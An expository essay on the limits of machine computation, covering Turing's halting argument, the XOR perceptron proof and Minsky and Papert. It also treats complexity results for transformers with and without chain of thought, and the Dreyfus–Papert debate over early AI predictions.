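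## Proved limits and promises that came too early

Some claims about what machines cannot do are theorems. A correct proof holds for every machine it covers, no matter how much engineering improves, but people often apply such proofs to machines or tasks outside their scope.

### Turing's mathematical objection

Turing discussed one such theorem in 1950 under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". In 1931 Kurt Gödel had shown that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Turing preferred a result of his own from the 1930s because it was directly about machines. It shows that any digital computer with unlimited storage that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some of them wrongly or not at all, however long it has.

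His example is a question about another machine: "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" The 1950 paper leaves out the proof, but a short version is easy to give. Call the computer M. We build a second machine, D, which contains a copy of M and a description of D itself. Whatever anyone asks D, it first gets its copy of M to work out whether D will ever answer "yes" to any question, and then does the opposite:

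- If M answers "yes", D answers "no" to everything, so M was wrong.
- If M answers "no", D answers "yes", so M was wrong.
- If M never answers, D never answers either. The right answer was "no", and M failed to give it.

The objection is that people have an ability machines lack, because they can see the right answer and M can't. Turing granted that catching M in a mistake makes us feel superior, but he pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. We also beat only one machine at a time, since another computer could answer this question about D correctly, though it would fail on a different question.

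In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a person could find the weak spot of any machine that supposedly matched his mind. The usual reply is that the person would first have to know a lot about the machine. If the machine has not answered, for instance, we can answer "no" only if we know that it never will, and there is no general method for finding that out. Nobody could find it out for a machine as complicated as a brain.

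People also face questions that only they can't answer correctly. If someone asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. If she says nothing, everyone else can see that the right answer was "no". This is only a riddle, but it shows that onlookers don't have to be cleverer than Alice to know an answer she can't give.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that a computer cannot carry out some part of human thought. He says that no such proof has won the general acceptance that Turing's proof about the halting problem has. Turing's theorem doesn't prove that machines cannot bluff or recognise triangles, because neither requires answering every question about what other machines will do.

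### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

A threshold unit is an artificial neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted total of its inputs is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine from the late 1950s, adjusted the weights of such a unit after each mistake. His rule eventually finds suitable weights if any exist.

For exclusive-or, none exist. The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is the smallest version of telling "different" from "same", which convolutional networks later failed to learn with ordinary training. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *t*, the unit has to satisfy four inequalities:

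1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least zero, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy them all.

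Two more units solve the problem by forming a hidden layer between the inputs and the output unit. Unit A outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs is above 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5. The output unit subtracts B's output from A's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
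| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published the best-known results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The machines they analyzed were stronger than a single unit reading raw inputs, because the unit could also use the results of fixed tests, each applied to some of the dots in a picture. With a test for "both inputs are 1", such a machine can compute exclusive-or by adding the inputs and subtracting 2 if the test succeeds.

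Minsky and Papert proved that this help is limited. Telling whether a picture has an odd number of black dots requires at least one test that covers every dot. Exclusive-or is this problem with two dots. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires tests that cover more and more dots as the pictures get larger.

These theorems are still true, but they cover only machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert did not prove that training networks with more layers would fail. They judged intuitively that this extension would be "sterile", and called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right.

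Researchers already knew that layered networks of threshold units could compute any logical function, but training them was difficult. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct output, and the training data don't include correct outputs for hidden units.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation. It replaces the sudden threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any weight slightly changes the network's error *E*. The training program then works backwards from the output to calculate how the error depends on each weight *w*, and changes the weight by:

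Δ*w* = −*ε* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Networks trained with backpropagation learned exclusive-or and larger odd-or-even problems. Unlike Rosenblatt's learning rule for perceptrons, backpropagation isn't guaranteed to find a solution when the network can represent one, and it can get stuck. Engineers now use it to train practically every language model.

Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper networks was therefore wrong, although their proofs were sound. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) had cited their work on the subject as a warning against trusting uninformed intuition about what such methods can do, but his own intuition about deeper networks misled him even though it was well informed.

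### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The transformers behind most language models have a fixed number of layers. Each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions, and one pass through all the layers produces one new word or part of a word. A longer text requires more computation in each layer but doesn't add layers, so a single pass can perform only a fixed number of steps that each depend on the one before.

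*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs about what transformers can compute. In one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the yes-or-no problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority". A majority gate is a simple threshold unit that outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The proof replaces each operation in the transformer with a small circuit and joins these circuits.

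The result assumes that the number of binary digits the network uses to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of digits is fixed, the transformer can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Unlimited precision would make the transformer much more powerful, but no real computer has it.

TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, so the limit still allows a good deal. One problem probably outside it is finding a ball hidden under one of five cups after a written list of swaps. Most experts believe that no circuit of this kind can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the underlying conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as widely believed. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that mathematicians haven't even ruled out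 that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

The limit also concerns texts of unlimited length. A model with a hundred layers might follow fifty swaps in one pass without any trouble.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can get past the limit by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because everything it writes becomes input for the next pass. It can write the ball's position after each swap, so each pass needs only the last position and the next swap. The table gives Kolaitis and Sengupta's main results for an input of length *n*.

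| Steps written | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything a Turing machine can solve in about *n* steps, and nothing that needs much more than *n*² |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To imitate one, the transformer writes down each step, including which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

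Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even slightly more steps let transformers solve additional problems. For any reasonable number of steps *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any *ε* above zero:

CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+*ε*))

CoT(*r*(*n*)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve in about *r*(*n*) steps. CoT(*n*^1.01) contains every problem in CoT(*n*) and some others, so transformers can solve some problems in about *n*^1.01 steps but not in about *n*.

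The proof doesn't need the conjecture about TC⁰. It starts from an old theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have more time. Transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other, but not very efficiently, so this theorem alone shows only that transformers can solve more problems with *t*⁹ steps than with *t*. Le and colleagues then add meaningless symbols to the input, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If slightly more steps never helped, they could repeat this to show that many more steps never helped either, which is false. They assume the same limited precision as before and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which positions exchange information.

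These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as with the early layered networks. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a proof by Kraus and colleagues that, under an idealised model of learning, transformers that learn from short examples of any problem outside TC⁰ don't reliably solve longer ones, even if they write out steps. The proof assumes a finite alphabet and a standard way of marking positions, so it may not apply to other designs.

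Writing out steps helps in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out intermediate steps, but only 5.2 per cent when trained to answer without them. The gap fits the theory, but a theorem about ever longer inputs can't fully explain it, because such problems take only a few steps.

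The claim that transformers cannot follow long chains of reasoning is therefore probably true of a single pass, but developers now routinely let models write at length before answering. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses another way around the limit, running the same layers repeatedly before producing a word.

### A chess champion within ten years

People who expected too much of machines have made similar mistakes. In 1957 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made several forecasts for the next ten years. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, who attributes them to Simon alone, quotes three:

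- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon and Newell had some reason for optimism. They had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and their General Problem Solver could work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river. In chess, a program at Los Alamos had played poor but legal games on a reduced board in 1956, and by 1957 another had played two "passable amateur games". But in 1955 Newell had written that the methods people proposed for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work.

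None of the three forecasts came true by 1967. Deep Blue won in 1997, forty years after the forecast. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra since the 1930s. Most psychological theories still aren't written as programs.

Dreyfus objected that an early success may not lead toward the goal. He later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that it does. A man climbing a tree can report steady progress toward the moon with every branch, even though he can't get there by climbing trees.

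The comparison doesn't fit chess well. Early programs searched through possible moves, and so did Deep Blue, on much faster hardware, so the early work did lead to the goal. The comparison better fits Simon's larger hope that machines would handle the whole range of problems that human minds do "in a visible future", because today's language models owe very little to the General Problem Solver.

### Dreyfus at the chessboard

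Dreyfus made his own mistakes about chess. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and AI*, he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" and told of a ten-year-old who had beaten one. Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence, he protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

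This was a fair defence of that sentence, but Dreyfus had also claimed that digital computers were near the boundary of what they could do. He listed chess among the activities in which significant progress would require an entirely different sort of computer. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program, which played respectable tournament chess, counted as significant progress. If it did, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If it didn't, the "near" boundary was beyond what most human players can do.

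Dreyfus had also tried to explain why programs played checkers well and chess badly. He thought a program could play checkers well by examining every possibility "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert replied that this was impossible. Even with only five legal moves per turn, there would be 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion.

The difference between checkers and chess is one of degree. A player has about 7 legal moves per turn in checkers and about 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead means considering 7⁶ sequences, or about 118,000, in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. If a computer can look six moves ahead in checkers, one about 6,200 times as fast could do the same in chess. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from very small ones and never asked what a larger one could do.

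### The "Unthinkable Fallacy"

Papert's main charge was that Dreyfus repeatedly took his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none exists. Papert called this the "Unthinkable Fallacy".

For example, Dreyfus argued that a computer could not work out the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. The meaning of each word depends on the context, and the context consists of the other words, so the computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with two equations:

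*x* + *y* = 101
*x* − *y* = 99

Here too, *x* depends on *y* and *y* depends on *x*, but anyone who knows some algebra can find that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Dreyfus also wrote that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, would perceive the lines as equal. Papert reported that some existing programs erred in the same direction as people.

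Papert also objected to Dreyfus's example of betting on horses. Dreyfus said a machine that left out some possibly relevant facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that people also leave facts out, and sometimes do worse than other people.

The memo is often insulting, and some of its replies prove less than Papert's tone suggests. The equations show that mutual dependence isn't always an obstacle, but they don't provide a method for understanding English. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious problem. Programs took decades to handle it well, and they now do it by learning from text. Dreyfus was right that the methods of his day had deep problems, but wrong to conclude that every digital computer would have them.

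Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier to building an intelligent robot. Some things are impossible for any finite machine. Others have to wait for better theories, more money or more talented people. Papert thought Dreyfus treated the last three kinds of barrier as if they were the first.

### What a promise needs

The lack of a proof that machines can't do X also doesn't show that they will. Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to expect failure, and he deliberately sets aside physical obstacles. Anyone who predicts that machines will do X needs a positive reason, such as a known mechanism, a measured trend or an existing example.

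Simon and Newell knew how chess programs could improve, since a program that searches further ahead generally plays better. But they also needed to know how quickly this would happen. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times as much computation. If computers double in speed every two years, they take about ten years to become 30 times faster. Faster hardware alone would have added about one move to a simple program's search by 1967. Better methods of skipping useless moves could add more, but someone had to invent them.

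A measured trend is better evidence about timing. Once programs played in tournaments, people could follow their ratings from year to year. But a man climbing a tree to reach the moon can also measure his progress, so a forecaster should have some idea why the trend will continue.

An existing example is good evidence that something is possible. Dreyfus accepted that the brain produces intelligent behaviour, and he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an intelligent agent from parts sufficiently like ours. He doubted only that a digital computer could produce such behaviour. But even a perfect example may not help predict when people will match it. Birds are heavier than air and had flown for millions of years, but nobody could have worked out from watching them that the first aeroplane would take off in 1903.
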